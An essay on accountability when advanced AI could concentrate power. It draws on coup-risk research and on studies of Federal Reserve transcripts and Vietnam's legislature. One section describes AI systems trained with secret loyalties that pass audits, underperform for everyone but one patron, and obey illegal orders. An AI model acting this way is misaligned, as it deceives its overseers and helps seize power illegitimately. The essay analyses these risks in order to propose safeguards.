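# Holding officials and elites accountable when AI concentrates power: between secrecy and total surveillance

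## What accountability requires and how AI could weaken it

Accountability is a relation in which power-holders must explain their conduct to others who can judge it and impose consequences. Ministers answer to parliaments, police officers to courts, and chief executives to their boards. The word began in bookkeeping. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens's 2007 article about the European Union, traces its roots to 1085, when William I made the property holders of England render a count of what they possessed. The ruler was then holding his subjects to account, and citizens could not demand an account from their rulers until much later.

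Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could weaken accountability. Heads of government and company leaders have always needed large numbers of people to carry out their decisions, and those people could refuse, resign or talk. If AI systems take over the work, a few leaders might govern without that restraint. The same systems could also make total surveillance possible, with a state continuously collecting information about nearly everyone's conduct, including their private lives. The difficulty is holding a small group of powerful people to account without either letting them act in secret or putting everyone under surveillance to catch them.

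### Information, judgement, consequence

Bovens describes accountability as a relation between an actor, who is an official or an organisation, and a forum, such as a parliament, court, audit office, superior or journalist. The actor has to inform the forum about their conduct and justify it. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences, which range from fines and criminal penalties to a veto, a call for resignation or a ruined reputation. When Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner, went before a Belgian criminal court and the European Court of Justice over allegations of nepotism and corruption, the publicity alone did much of the damage.

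For Bovens, the relation counts as accountability only if the actor could face a penalty, because otherwise the actor is merely handing over information. The penalty doesn't have to be imposed, and it can come from someone other than the forum. An ombudsman, for example, can expose waste and leave it to parliament to press the minister. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the scholar Olsen, who includes in accountability the work of "building and applying capabilities for sanctioning inappropriate conduct". As "building" implies, people set up a forum's ability to punish beforehand, and they can lose it.

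Transparency means making information about decisions or decision-makers available to people outside the deciding group. Bovens treats it as a prerequisite for accountability but not accountability itself, since publishing information does not guarantee that any particular forum will examine it. A ministry can post every contract on a website that no one with authority reads. A court or committee can also call an official to account over documents the public never sees. Such closed oversight has the full structure of accountability with very little transparency, but the public has to trust the overseers.

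What people disclose also matters. When a health minister awards a hospital contract, outsiders might learn the decision (which firm, at what price), the reasons for it, the deliberation behind it (who argued what, which adviser had doubts), or facts about the minister's private life, such as a home address or medical history. Debates about openness often fail to distinguish these kinds of information, though the case for publishing each differs a good deal.

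A forum can hardly judge a decision without knowing what was decided and why. It is harder to say whether the forum should also see the deliberation. Advisers who expect to read their words in the newspaper have reason to keep doubts to themselves and avoid half-formed ideas, and negotiators can find it impossible to give ground while their own supporters watch. That is a serious argument for confidential deliberation, in which participants keep their discussion before a decision from the public, for a time or permanently. But the reasons a minister gives afterwards may not be the real ones, and the record of the discussion may be the only evidence of that. Delayed disclosure, where officials publish the record after a fixed time or once they have decided, tries to preserve some of the freedom to speak and compromise while still giving the public some of that evidence.

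A forum usually learns little about how decision-makers use their office from their private lives, and publishing private details can endanger their families. But the boundary between private and public matters can shift. The minister's shares in the winning firm are private property but obviously relevant, and Bovens observes that in English-speaking countries politicians may even have to answer for their sexual propriety.

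### The people rulers have needed

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, starts from the premise that even dictators rely on others. Armies need soldiers, governments need civil servants, and economies need workers, so some power stays spread through society whatever the constitution provides. *Extreme power concentration*, a research profile from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that running Amazon takes about 1.5 million. Leaders of such undertakings have to persuade many people that the work is good, or at least tolerable.

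People who object to an order can refuse it, resign over it or leak it. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered the US attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson refused and resigned, the deputy attorney general also refused, and the next in line, Robert Bork, carried out the order. The refusals still showed Congress and the public that same night that senior law officers thought the order intolerable, and Nixon left office within ten months.

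Insiders can restrain a leader even when their motives are selfish. Armitage (2026), in *Regime Fragility in the United States*, a newsletter review of research on dictatorships, reports that two-thirds of the dictators in the political scientist Milan Svolik's data were removed by their own insiders, many of whom presumably wanted power for themselves. In mature democracies, by contrast, coups are very rare. Forethought attributes this to soldiers who stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to do the same.

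A toy calculation shows how much secrecy depends on the number of people involved. Suppose that a plot needs *n* participants and that each of them independently has a 1% chance of exposing it. The plot stays hidden with probability 0.99^*n*, which is about 95% for 5 people, 50% for 69, and under 1% for 500. The 1% is invented, but any small fixed chance gives the same pattern. A leader who replaces 495 of the 500 people with obedient machines raises the chance of secrecy from under 1% to about 95%, even if the remaining five are no more loyal than before.

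The independence assumption is the weak point. Leaders pick confederates they trust and tell most of their staff very little, so many of the 500 would have nothing to expose. People also take cues from one another. Forethought notes that coups often succeed by looking inevitable, which discourages opposition. Suppose that half the time the plot looks shaky and each participant has a 2% chance of talking, while the other half it looks unstoppable and nobody talks. The average is still 1%, but 500 people would keep the secret about half the time. If the average stays the same, a shared mood like this can only help the plotters, because the chance of secrecy, (1 − *p*)^*n*, is a convex function of *p*, so the silent periods add more to it than the talkative periods take away. Dependence can also hurt the plotters where one witness is easy to dismiss, because the first person to speak makes it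 safer for a second.

AI workers largely lack independence from one another. A million copies of one model are closer to one participant than to a million, so whether one copy would stay silent or report wrongdoing, the rest would probably do the same. Forethought proposes that developers configure AI systems to alert independent outsiders when someone asks for help with a coup, and every copy of a model configured this way would share that disposition.

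### Three routes to an AI-enabled coup

An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of power by a small group that relies on AI instead of human supporters. Forethought's analysis concerns AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. In April 2025, Forethought considered such AI well beyond existing systems. It identifies three risk factors, and each damages a different part of accountability.

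**AI workforces loyal only to institutional leaders.** Leaders have to earn and keep the loyalty of human subordinates, but a developer could train an AI workforce to obey one person. This might happen openly and without any plot, because leaders have legitimate authority and it is hard to specify when a machine should defy them. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the military buys robots that follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when they conflict, so the robots carry out some illegal orders. Replacing staff in this way removes the people who would have refused orders or leaked information. Forethought worries most about this in the military, but also singles out bodies that check the executive, such as electoral commissions. It is therefore interested in rules that limit how governments may use AI.

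**Secret loyalties.** A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, trained into an AI system, to serve one person or group. Forethought thinks the most likely culprit is an executive at a leading AI company. In its scenario, the executive has obedient AI researchers build the loyalty into the next generation of models, which pass it to their successors, and eventually one of those successors controls military equipment. A secret loyalty weakens accountability by corrupting the information it depends on, because the system can pass every test and leave the inspector's report wrong. In 2025 Forethought judged that it would be hard to do this to a prominent model unnoticed, because the known techniques were crude and took a lot of technical work. Once AI does the research, fewer human colleagues will be around to notice. Detection methods should improve too, but auditors may have weaker AI than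 the company they audit, or too little access to its training data.

**Exclusive access to capabilities.** Rising costs, feedback from AI that speeds up AI research, and government centralisation could leave fewer projects at the frontier. Within a project, security rules might confine the strongest models to a few senior people. This creates a dilemma, because the restrictions that keep a hacking tool from terrorists also give those senior people exclusive control of it. Forethought proposes sharing dangerous capabilities with several trusted bodies and giving the public redacted information. Without these measures, a legislature may receive all the documents it asks for and still be unable to judge them or resist the people who wrote them.

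A few companies already control most of the supply of AI hardware. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 83% by value in the first quarter of 2026, and reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. These companies have many employees, so we can infer little from their shares about how few individuals could use the capacity on their own.

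The risk factors also reinforce one another. AI researchers that are openly obedient are the obvious tool for inserting secret loyalties into models. A secretly loyal model could then help the person it serves fully while underperforming for everyone else, which gives that person exclusive access. A plotter also would not need to control the whole army. Forethought points to past coups in which a few battalions were enough because other units did not intervene.

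### Losing influence without a coup

People could lose control of institutions without anyone seizing power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give two reasons why economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also need human labour and thought to function, so they have to meet people's needs reasonably well. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%.

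If AI becomes cheaper than human workers, firms and states will have less need for human labour. Firms that keep humans in charge would lose ground to firms that do not. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to care whether its citizens are healthy, educated or represented. Companies grown rich on automation could lobby for rules that favour more of it. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that societies that depended entirely on human labour have revoked rights and committed genocide, but they argue that this dependence limited how far abuse could go, because a system that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. They add that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

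This is in some ways a worse problem for accountability than a coup, because Bovens's definition requires an actor with conduct to explain. A board that automates one department because its competitors did can justify its decision, and so can the next board, but no forum has examined the combined effect of those decisions. The argument rests on a strong premise, however. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, finds that they share an assumption of uninterrupted progress in AI alongside the gradual loss of human influence. If progress stalled, voters and legislatures would have longer to respond.

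### How likely is it, and who would do it?

Any estimate here is guesswork, but *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026) offers a useful breakdown. Its pseudonymous author, nonplus, gives odds of roughly 23% that a group of under 25 people will come to control humanity's future. The estimate depends on two assumptions: superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrives this century, and AI systems reliably do what the people in charge of them want. Someone who doubts either assumption would put the chance lower. The ranges are wide, and nonplus says they mix gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates.

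On this estimate, most of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and a democratic leader who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader come to about 8%. In nonplus's view, the main obstacle for such a leader is the home government, which can notice a firm's growing power and is strong enough to stop it.

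In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) worries more about companies. The leading developers have stayed within a few months of one another, but if AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead that small could become an enormous gap in ability. Police and armed forces might then depend on one company's AI to protect them from that same AI. Cotra would require companies to sell any model they use internally and to train models to obey the law over the company, with a third party verifying both. One reader replied that partial or full nationalisation was much more likely, which brings the concern back to the head of government. The two views are closer than they look, because nonplus's argument about companies holds only while the state can see what a company has and act on it.

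Sceptics doubt that power would concentrate nearly this much. 80,000 Hours, which considers the problem among the most pressing in the world, sets out several of their reasons. The feedback loop in AI research may never start, or may peter out and let trailing developers catch up. Competition may keep strong models available to ordinary people. AI could make government more transparent and direct democracy more practical. And people who are powerful today will fight to keep their power, so any would-be autocrat will face well-resourced opponents. So far, the narrow gap between the top developers supports the sceptics' view.

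The main reply is that checks and balances that evolved over centuries at human speeds may not carry over to AI speeds. Rose Hadshar of Forethought expresses this doubt in a quotation in Qureshi's introduction to an 80,000 Hours interview. Hadshar adds in the interview that society may lose the ability to understand what is happening, either because change comes too fast or because powerful people deliberately obscure it. This loss of understanding seems to be the crux, because rival companies, courts and legislatures can adapt to a threat they notice in time. The sceptical case is therefore stronger where outsiders have good information than where a few insiders control it.

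More surveillance does not necessarily improve accountability. Cheap AI labour would also let governments use legal powers that they now lack the staff to exercise, and Forethought expects the results to include wider surveillance and selective prosecution of opponents. Cotra imagines a world where drones can hunt down anyone and people accept AI-run surveillance and policing as protection. Whoever controlled that apparatus would know a great deal about the public without necessarily revealing anything new about themselves.

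For any check on power, whether it is a central bank's transcripts or an audit of an AI company, four questions matter more than how open it sounds. Does it reveal the decision, the reasons, the deliberation or the private life, and to whom? Do those people see it in time to change the outcome? What can they do about it? Who can remove the check? Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of its proposed safeguards while seizing power. It expects safeguards that no single party can remove to hold up better, such as contract terms that a government cannot rewrite on its own.

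## The Federal Reserve: private deliberation put on the record

Officials usually defend private deliberation by arguing that it leads to better decisions. Outsiders can rarely check this, because they have no record of the closed meetings to compare with open ones. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, is an exception. In 1993 the members of its interest-rate committee learned that the Fed had kept transcripts of meetings they had thought were private. Members have spoken for the public record ever since, so researchers can compare how the same people argued before and after.

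### The case for closed doors

The delegates who drafted the US Constitution in Philadelphia in 1787 met in secret and agreed to repeat nothing outside. James Madison, who took the fullest notes, defended the rule many years later. He said that delegates who had taken a position in public would have felt obliged to stick to it, whereas in private they could drop it once they stopped believing it. He thought an open convention would never have produced a constitution. His notes were published in 1840, four years after his death.

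Secrecy also made compromise easier. Delegates from the large states wanted seats in both houses of Congress allocated by population, but eventually accepted equal votes for every state in the Senate. They could present the finished bargain at home, with their gains alongside their concessions. If newspapers had reported each concession as it was made, opponents could have attacked it before the delegates had any gains to show.

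The political theorist Jon Elster compared the Philadelphia convention with the French assembly that wrote a constitution between 1789 and 1791. The French deputies debated in front of packed galleries, and people in Paris circulated lists of how they had voted. Elster found that they played to the audience more and argued less seriously than the delegates in Philadelphia, who met in secret. But he also found that secrecy let delegates bargain bluntly for their own interests, as when those from South Carolina and Georgia threatened to stay out of the union unless it protected the slave trade. Speakers with an audience have to present selfish demands as good for everyone, which can limit what they ask for. Comparing two assemblies can't isolate the effect of secrecy, though, because the French one also had about 1,200 deputies to Philadelphia's 55 and met during a revolution.

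The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham made the classic case for publicity in an essay on legislatures, written around 1791. He argued that people in power face constant temptation, and that knowing the public is watching is the most reliable check on it. On this view, the privacy that lets delegates abandon bad ideas also lets them sell their votes. Bentham allowed exceptions where publicity would help an enemy or needlessly hurt innocent people. His argument assumes that the public can criticise freely, which a ruling party may not permit.

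### How an audience changes expert advice

Economists have turned both positions into predictions. They start from career concerns, the idea that an expert's prospects depend on how able other people think the expert is. *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017) describes two effects that transparency could have on experts with these concerns. Under the discipline effect, committee members prepare more thoroughly because outsiders will see the quality of their work. Under the conformity effect, members who are unsure of their own ability stay close to the group to avoid being alone in a mistake. Some models instead predict that experts who know how able they are will exaggerate their disagreement to look clever.

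Either way, newcomers should react most, because outsiders know least about them. Lawrence Roos, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, similarly thought that young, ambitious colleagues with families to support were more cautious about opposing the Fed's governors.

*The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) distinguishes information about an expert's action from information about its consequences. An invented example shows why the distinction matters. Suppose a central bank should hold its interest rate in 70% of cases and cut it in 30%. Half of its advisers are able and always read the economy correctly, while the other half are right 60% of the time. Advisers don't know which kind they are, and they care only about their reputation. If they all follow their own reading, their advice is right 80% of the time. Even when a reading points to a cut, the less common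 option, it is right 63% of the time, so the bank would want to hear it.

Now suppose the public sees the advice but never learns whether it was right. Able advisers recommend a cut 30% of the time. Weaker advisers do so 46% of the time, because they misread many cases that call for holding. A recommendation to cut lowers the estimated chance that an adviser is able from 50% to 39%, and a recommendation to hold raises it to 56%. Every adviser now has a reason to recommend holding, whatever they privately think. If they all do, the advice is right only 70% of the time, and nobody can tell the able advisers from the weak ones. *The wrong kind of transparency* identifies both the worse decisions and the loss of information about ability.

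The incentive changes if the public learns whether the advice was right. Correct advice raises the estimated chance that an adviser is able to 62.5%, and a mistake lowers it to zero, so advisers do best by following their own judgment. Publishing the advice as well does no harm in this example. In a 2002 version of the paper, Prat finds more generally that transparency about actions and transparency about consequences complement each other. This is another reason to delay disclosure, besides sparing officials embarrassment, because readers can see how the decision turned out by the time the record appears.

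### The transcripts nobody expected

When every seat is full, the Fed's rate-setting body, the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), consists of seven governors based in Washington and 12 presidents of regional Reserve Banks. All 19 join the discussion, but only 12 vote at any one time. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write minutes, and members believed that the staff then erased the tapes. The staff did record over the tapes, but they first typed a nearly verbatim transcript of each meeting and kept a copy.

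The transcripts' existence came to light because Representative Henry Gonzalez was pressing the Fed to be more open. Most FOMC members learned of them during a conference call on 15 October 1993, as they prepared for a congressional hearing. Alan Greenspan, then the Fed's chair, resisted publication. He told the House Banking Committee that members needed to test half-formed ideas on one another, and that publicity would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Political pressure grew, and the Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay. It formally extended the rule to future meetings in February 1995, although members could anticipate this from late 1993.

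Researchers call this a natural experiment, because events outside their control changed one condition much as an experimenter would. It is hard to isolate the effect of openness by comparing an open committee with a closed one, since the two may differ in many other ways. Here the same people were doing the same job before and after the change. They had not asked for it, it surprised most of them, and the earlier transcripts recorded what they said when they thought no outsider would ever read it. Four members had found out earlier in 1993, but when Hansen and colleagues dropped them from the analysis, the estimated effects tended to get larger.

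Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, were the first to use the episode this way. They relied on what members said because formal votes hid most of the disagreement. Meade had read the transcripts from 1989 to 1997 and coded whether each member agreed with Greenspan's proposal or wanted a higher or lower rate. Members voiced less dissent once they knew the public would read the transcripts. Votes can still hide disagreement today. The University of Texas at Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) describes lasting differences between members over how many jobs are lost in bringing inflation down, even though the committee often presents a united front.

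A simple comparison of before and after is weak, however, because the economy and the subjects the committee discussed also changed during the 1990s. Members might have disagreed less because those subjects were less contentious.

### Measuring five million words

Hansen and colleagues tried to get around this problem. They collected the transcripts of all 149 meetings under Greenspan, from 1987 to 2006, about 5.5 million words in total. They focused on two parts of each meeting. In the first, members describe the state of the economy, mostly from prepared material. In the second, Greenspan proposes a policy and the others respond, so the discussion is less scripted. Discipline should show up mainly in the first part and conformity in the second.

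Some of their measures are simple counts of words, statements, questions and numbers. To measure what members talked about, they used a topic model called latent Dirichlet allocation. It finds groups of words that tend to occur together, called topics, and treats each speech as a mixture of them. Each topic gives a probability to every word in the vocabulary. A word's expected share of a speech is the average of its probabilities in the topics, weighted by how much of the speech is on each topic. In an invented example, 60% of a speech is about inflation and 40% is about growth. If "price" makes up 5% of the words on inflation and 1% of the words on growth, it should make up 3.4% of the speech. The computer starts with the words and works backwards to the topics and their shares.

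The researchers set the number of topics at 40 and labeled them afterwards, with names such as "inflation" and "trade". They then used Meade's coding of dissent to select the topics that best predicted disagreement with Greenspan, 12 for the economic discussion and 10 for the policy discussion. From these they calculated how narrow a range of topics each member covered, how closely the member's topics matched the committee average, and how likely someone with that mix of topics was to agree with Greenspan.

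The first comparison was a simple one between roughly four years on each side of the change. After the change, members made 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions in the policy discussion, but spoke 30% more words. They gave longer speeches and argued less, much as Greenspan had feared.

To separate the effect of publicity from everything else that changed, Hansen and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences. It asks whether newcomers changed more than veterans did. The equation, in words, is:

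speech measure = a constant for the member + a constant for the meeting + *η* × experience + *φ* × experience × *T* + error

Here experience is the number of years a member has worked in the Fed system, and *T* is 1 from November 1993 and 0 before. The member constant accounts for personal habits, and the meeting constant accounts for anything that affected everyone at once, such as a recession. *φ* measures how the effect of experience changed when the meetings went on the record. For numbers used in the economic discussion, *φ* is −0.21. This means that after the change, a newcomer used about 4.2 more numbers per meeting, relative to a colleague with 20 more years of experience, than the earlier pattern would predict. That is about half of the 8.3 numbers members had used on average before the change.

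The table shows the same comparison for each measure, as a percentage of its average before the change. "Unclear" means the estimate was not statistically significant.

| Newcomers compared with veterans | Economic discussion | Policy discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers used | +48% | +78% |
| Share of time on data topics | +24% | unclear |
| Statements made | unclear | −34% |
| Questions asked | unclear | −52% |
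| Concentration on a few policy topics | unclear | +9% |
| Similarity to the committee's topics (one of three measures) | −7% | +5.5% |
| Predicted chance of not dissenting | not measured | +3.5% |

In the economic discussion, newcomers brought more data and strayed further from their colleagues' topics, which fits the discipline effect. In the policy discussion, they said less, asked far fewer questions and stayed closer to the group, which fits conformity.

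Some of these results are more solid than others. As a check, the researchers reran the analysis on the earlier meetings, pretending that the change had happened in October 1990. Almost nothing was significant, as it should be. But the false date produced a 47.5% increase in newcomers' use of numbers in the economic discussion, almost exactly the size of the real result. Hansen and colleagues attribute this to noise because the estimate was very imprecise. Even so, it makes the real result weaker evidence of discipline than it looks. The increased use of numbers in the policy discussion holds up better, because the false date produced a decrease there.

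The evidence on dissent is also fragile. The 3.5% increase was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used 70 topics instead of 40, although its size barely changed. The result was not significant either when they used Meade's coding of dissent directly. The fall in questions is better evidence that publicity made newcomers more cautious.

### Did better preparation make up for less debate?

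More data could improve deliberation and less argument could harm it, so Hansen and colleagues looked for a measure of the net effect. They reasoned that if a member's remarks contain useful information, colleagues will take up the same topics later. Their influence score compares what each member talks about with what everyone else talks about later in the same meeting or at the next one. It works like PageRank, the algorithm that ranks a web page highly if other highly ranked pages link to it. A member scores highly when high-scoring colleagues go on to discuss the same topics.

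After 1993, newcomers' influence rose relative to that of veterans, by 2% to 7% within a meeting and by 1% to 6% from one meeting to the next, depending on how the researchers measured similarity. Newcomers' influence at the next meeting on Greenspan, who largely decided policy as chair, rose by 2% to 12%. Within a meeting, only one of the three measures showed a clear increase in their influence on him, and it was only weakly significant. In a plain-language summary of their 2014 working paper, Hansen and colleagues concluded that transparency had probably helped overall, though it made debate more sterile.

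The influence score is not enough on its own to support that conclusion. It ranks members against one another, so it shows that newcomers gained ground, but not that the committee as a whole became better informed. It would miss a loss of frankness that affected everyone equally, and it can't detect doubts that nobody dares to voice. The score also tracks topics rather than opinions, so a newcomer who made a poor argument about inflation would look influential if four colleagues responded by rebutting it.

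Conformity might even raise a newcomer's influence score. Committees tend to return to the same subjects, so a newcomer who copies the group's agenda at one meeting will seem to predict its agenda at the next. The table shows newcomers moving closer to the group in the policy discussion, which the researchers used to measure influence between meetings. The objection applies less to influence within a meeting, which they measured by comparing newcomers' remarks on the economy with the later policy discussion. Hansen and colleagues themselves say that newcomers' greater influence does not show that monetary policy improved.

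The transcripts also omit what members say outside meetings. Laurence Meyer, a former governor, recalled that Greenspan visited each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. He did not make these visits to the regional presidents, and the main results were stronger when Hansen and colleagues looked at the presidents alone. So private conversations with governors probably don't explain the findings. But some of the real argument may have taken place in those conversations, and the transcripts would not show it.

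### What to record and how long to wait

The Fed now publishes a policy statement straight after each meeting, minutes some weeks later and the full transcript after five years. By then it is too late to reverse an interest-rate decision. A chair's term lasts four years, so the Senate can confirm a chair for a second term before any transcript from the first is published. The main penalty is damage to a member's reputation, and the risk of that was enough to change how members spoke. That risk might do much less to restrain a leader who did not expect to need another job or anyone's good opinion.

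Kevin Warsh, who became chair in 2026, thinks the transcripts do the debate more harm than good. According to Reuters' *Curbing release of Fed meeting transcripts may improve debate* (2026), he said in a 2023 interview that officials hedge because they don't want to look wrong in hindsight. This conflicts with Prat's model, in which knowing the outcome encourages honest advice. But the advisers in the example above have to choose between two options, while real committee members can also make vague remarks, which are hard to prove wrong however much later they are read.

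Warsh proposed recording only the final round, in which members explain their votes. His model is the Bank of England, for which he carried out a review in 2014. Its rate-setters debate freely on the first day and read out prepared positions on the second. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day after eight years, and it does not record the first. Hansen and colleagues favour this split. Members do their thinking before the second day, so publishing its transcript should encourage preparation without discouraging anyone from changing their mind.

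Donald Kohn, a former vice chair of the Fed who worked on the original decision as a staff member, told Reuters that the transcripts had impeded discussion "to some extent". He added that members also came better prepared, and that recent chairs have themselves made meetings less spontaneous by hearing colleagues' views beforehand. Sarah Binder, a political scientist who has written a history of the Fed's relations with politicians, warned that ending the recordings would breed suspicion at a time when President Trump was seeking more influence over the Fed.

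The rule had not changed when Warsh took office, but he quickly opened the question of changing it. American Banker's *'We have a task force for that'* reports that he declined in June 2026 to say which practices he wanted to change and described his colleagues as open to reform. A task force on communications followed. Its three leaders include Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, according to the Federal Reserve's *Communications* (2026). *Ex-Richmond Fed official calls for greater FOMC transparency* (Koroes, 2026) reports that Hetzel, a former Fed official, wants the Fed to move in the opposite direction and publish transcripts sooner, along with the Tealbook, the staff's briefing on forecasts and policy options.

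Whether a discussion is recorded matters more than exactly how long the record stays secret. If the Fed stopped taping the first round, nobody could ever check whether the reasons members gave in the second were their real ones. A longer delay would protect speakers and preserve that evidence. The European Central Bank, for example, set a 30-year wait for the minutes of meetings held before 2015, and few of the speakers will still have careers to protect when those minutes are released.

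## Vietnam's National Assembly: publicity under a ruling party

Publicity is riskier for delegates to Vietnam's National Assembly than it was for Fed members, who risked embarrassment and perhaps a worse next job if the published transcripts showed they had argued badly. The Communist Party is the only legal party, its officials decide who may stand for election, and voters cannot remove it from power. Foreign donors have still paid to publicise what legislators do in authoritarian countries, hoping that journalists and campaign groups could hold legislators accountable in place of voters. It isn't obvious that this helps, because delegates are meant to question the rulers who can punish them.

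### Criticism that stays in the room

The assembly that sat from 2007 to 2011 had 493 delegates. Elections had 1.5 to two candidates per seat, but party-controlled provincial boards chose the local candidates and decided who ran against whom. Central institutions in Hanoi nominated other candidates, usually for easier districts.

Twice a year, delegates spend two days questioning ministers, and these query sessions can be uncomfortable for the ministers. One delegate asked the information minister what customers could do when phone companies overcharged them. When the minister failed to answer, the delegate asked again, and the minister had to admit he knew nothing about the problem. A transport minister resigned after failing to defend his role in a corruption scandal. But most delegates stay silent, and only about a third of those who speak criticise top leaders.

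Malesky, Schuler and Tran (2012), in *The Adverse Effects of Sunshine*, explain why a ruling party would tolerate this. According to co-optation theory, rulers give potential opponents a seat and a limited say over policy, and in return they hear about grievances before these turn into unrest. The arrangement depends on keeping disputes contained. A leader may accept a blunt question in the chamber but fear the same question in public, because it would show the whole country that the elite is divided.

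The theory predicts that publicity will make delegates more cautious in query sessions, much as it did newcomers at the Fed. It should also make them more active in debates on bills, where they can show effort without embarrassing a minister.

### Scorecards for 144 delegates

The researchers tested this with VietnamNet, the country's leading online newspaper. The experiment covered 463 delegates and left out members of the Politburo, the party's top leadership. The researchers grouped the delegates by who had nominated them, whether they served full time, whether they were past retirement age and how many questions they had asked before. They then chose 144 at random to receive public profiles.

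From January 2010 the profiles carried photographs, news articles and biographies. VietnamNet offered all 144 delegates an interview, but only 59 accepted. Just before the assembly met in May, the newspaper hand-delivered letters telling the delegates that their pages had a large audience and would carry everything they said. A scorecard, updated daily, then counted each delegate's speeches and questions, and showed how many of the questions criticised government policy and how many concerned the delegate's constituents, province or profession. It also compared each delegate with the most active, average and least active members.

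This information was already public. Television showed parts of the sessions, and the assembly posted transcripts online. But the transcripts ran to 200 pages or more, and the researchers and several assistants needed over a month to count what each delegate had said. The authorities also told journalists every week which stories they could not cover. So the experiment tested the effect of making a public record easier to use, whereas the Fed had released a record that was previously private.

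### Less criticism where more people were online

Malesky and colleagues compared how the behaviour of delegates with and without a profile changed between the November 2009 and June 2010 sessions. On average, the profiles made no measurable difference. But the estimate is imprecise, and the experiment could have missed a rise or fall of more than half the June average of 0.37 questions per delegate.

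A profile should matter more where more people can read it, so the researchers also looked at internet subscriptions, which ranged from 0.22 per 100 residents in rural Thai Binh to 8.63 in Hanoi. Their fullest model gives:

effect of a profile on questions asked = 0.27 − 0.18 × subscriptions per 100 residents

effect on the critical share of questions, in percentage points = 2.8 − 1.9 × subscriptions per 100 residents

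At eight subscriptions, about the level in Hanoi and Ho Chi Minh City, a profile lowers the number of questions by slightly more than one and the share that are critical by about 12 percentage points.

The table gives the main estimates, with 95% intervals calculated from the standard errors. "Points" are percentage points.

| Effect of a profile | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Questions asked, average effect | +0.02 | −0.27 to +0.30 |
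| Critical share, average effect | +0.9 points | −2.6 to +4.5 |
| Change in the effect on questions, per extra subscription | −0.18 | −0.23 to −0.13 |
| Change in the effect on critical share, per extra subscription | −1.9 points | −2.5 to −1.2 |
| Change in the effect on speeches about bills, per extra subscription | +0.09 | +0.02 to +0.16 |
| Chance of renomination | −9.5 points | −19.7 to +0.7 |
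| Chance of winning, if renominated | −4.6 points | −15.2 to +6.0 |
| Chance of promotion after the election | −1.2 points | −12.4 to +10.0 |

The 12-point figure is a gap between two groups, and only part of it comes from delegates with profiles becoming less critical. In a simpler model without control variables, the gap at eight subscriptions is about 10 points, because the critical share fell by about 4 points among delegates with profiles and rose by about 6 among those without. The estimate also depends on the baseline. When the researchers compared the June session with each delegate's average over the previous five sessions, the coefficients implied a drop of about 0.4 questions and 5 points at the same level of internet use. The effect is in the same direction but less than half as large.

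Very few provinces had close to eight internet subscriptions per 100 residents, and the usual formulas can understate uncertainty when a result depends on a handful of places. Other differences between cities and the countryside could also explain the pattern. The researchers suggest that leaders in well-connected provinces may keep their delegates quiet because they hope for promotion to Hanoi, but they had no data to test this. They did not find the same pattern when they replaced internet use with provincial wealth or with transfers from the central budget.

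In debates on bills, delegates with profiles in well-connected provinces made more speeches, about 0.6 more at eight subscriptions. The theory explains this better than a general fear of speaking would, because delegates seem to have moved their effort from embarrassing ministers to commenting on drafts. However, this comparison covers only one session because the researchers had no complete transcripts of earlier debates.

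### Who did the punishing

The assembly's next election, in 2011, gave the party a chance to reward or punish delegates. Malesky and colleagues found that profiled delegates were about 10 percentage points less likely to keep their seats, mostly because fewer of them won renomination. They found no sign that voters were responsible, since turnout, spoiled ballots and confidence in the assembly were much the same whether or not a district's delegate had a profile.

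If the party was punishing critics, delegates who kept asking questions despite the publicity should have done worst, and some results fit this prediction. Each question a profiled delegate asked was associated with a chance of promotion nearly 5 percentage points lower, from a base of 22%, although this was only weakly significant. Each question was also associated with a vote share almost 5 points higher among winning candidates without profiles, but not among winners with profiles.

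The party also seems to have used election districts as a reward. On average, profiled delegates got easier districts, and only those who asked questions tended to lose this advantage. The researchers interpret this as the party rewarding silence. The paper's introduction, however, describes profiled delegates as facing harder districts.

The renomination result fits less neatly with the idea that critics were punished, because profiled delegates who asked more questions were no less likely to win renomination than those who kept quiet. Malesky and colleagues suggest that visibility alone made a delegate threatening, which is a different explanation. The evidence on punishment has other weaknesses. Delegates chose how many questions to ask after they knew about the profiles, so the comparison between outspoken and silent delegates is no longer random. The election analysis also includes 36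 regressions, a few of which would probably look significant by chance. The researchers warn that these results should not be treated as conclusive.

Central officials could already identify the party's critics from the transcripts, and ministers had heard the questions in person. The scorecards may have helped provincial boards compare delegates, but on the co-optation theory, their main effect was to make the same criticism more damaging to the leadership by giving it a larger audience. This gave rulers more reason to punish criticism, and so gave delegates more reason to avoid it.

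### Did sunshine work after all?

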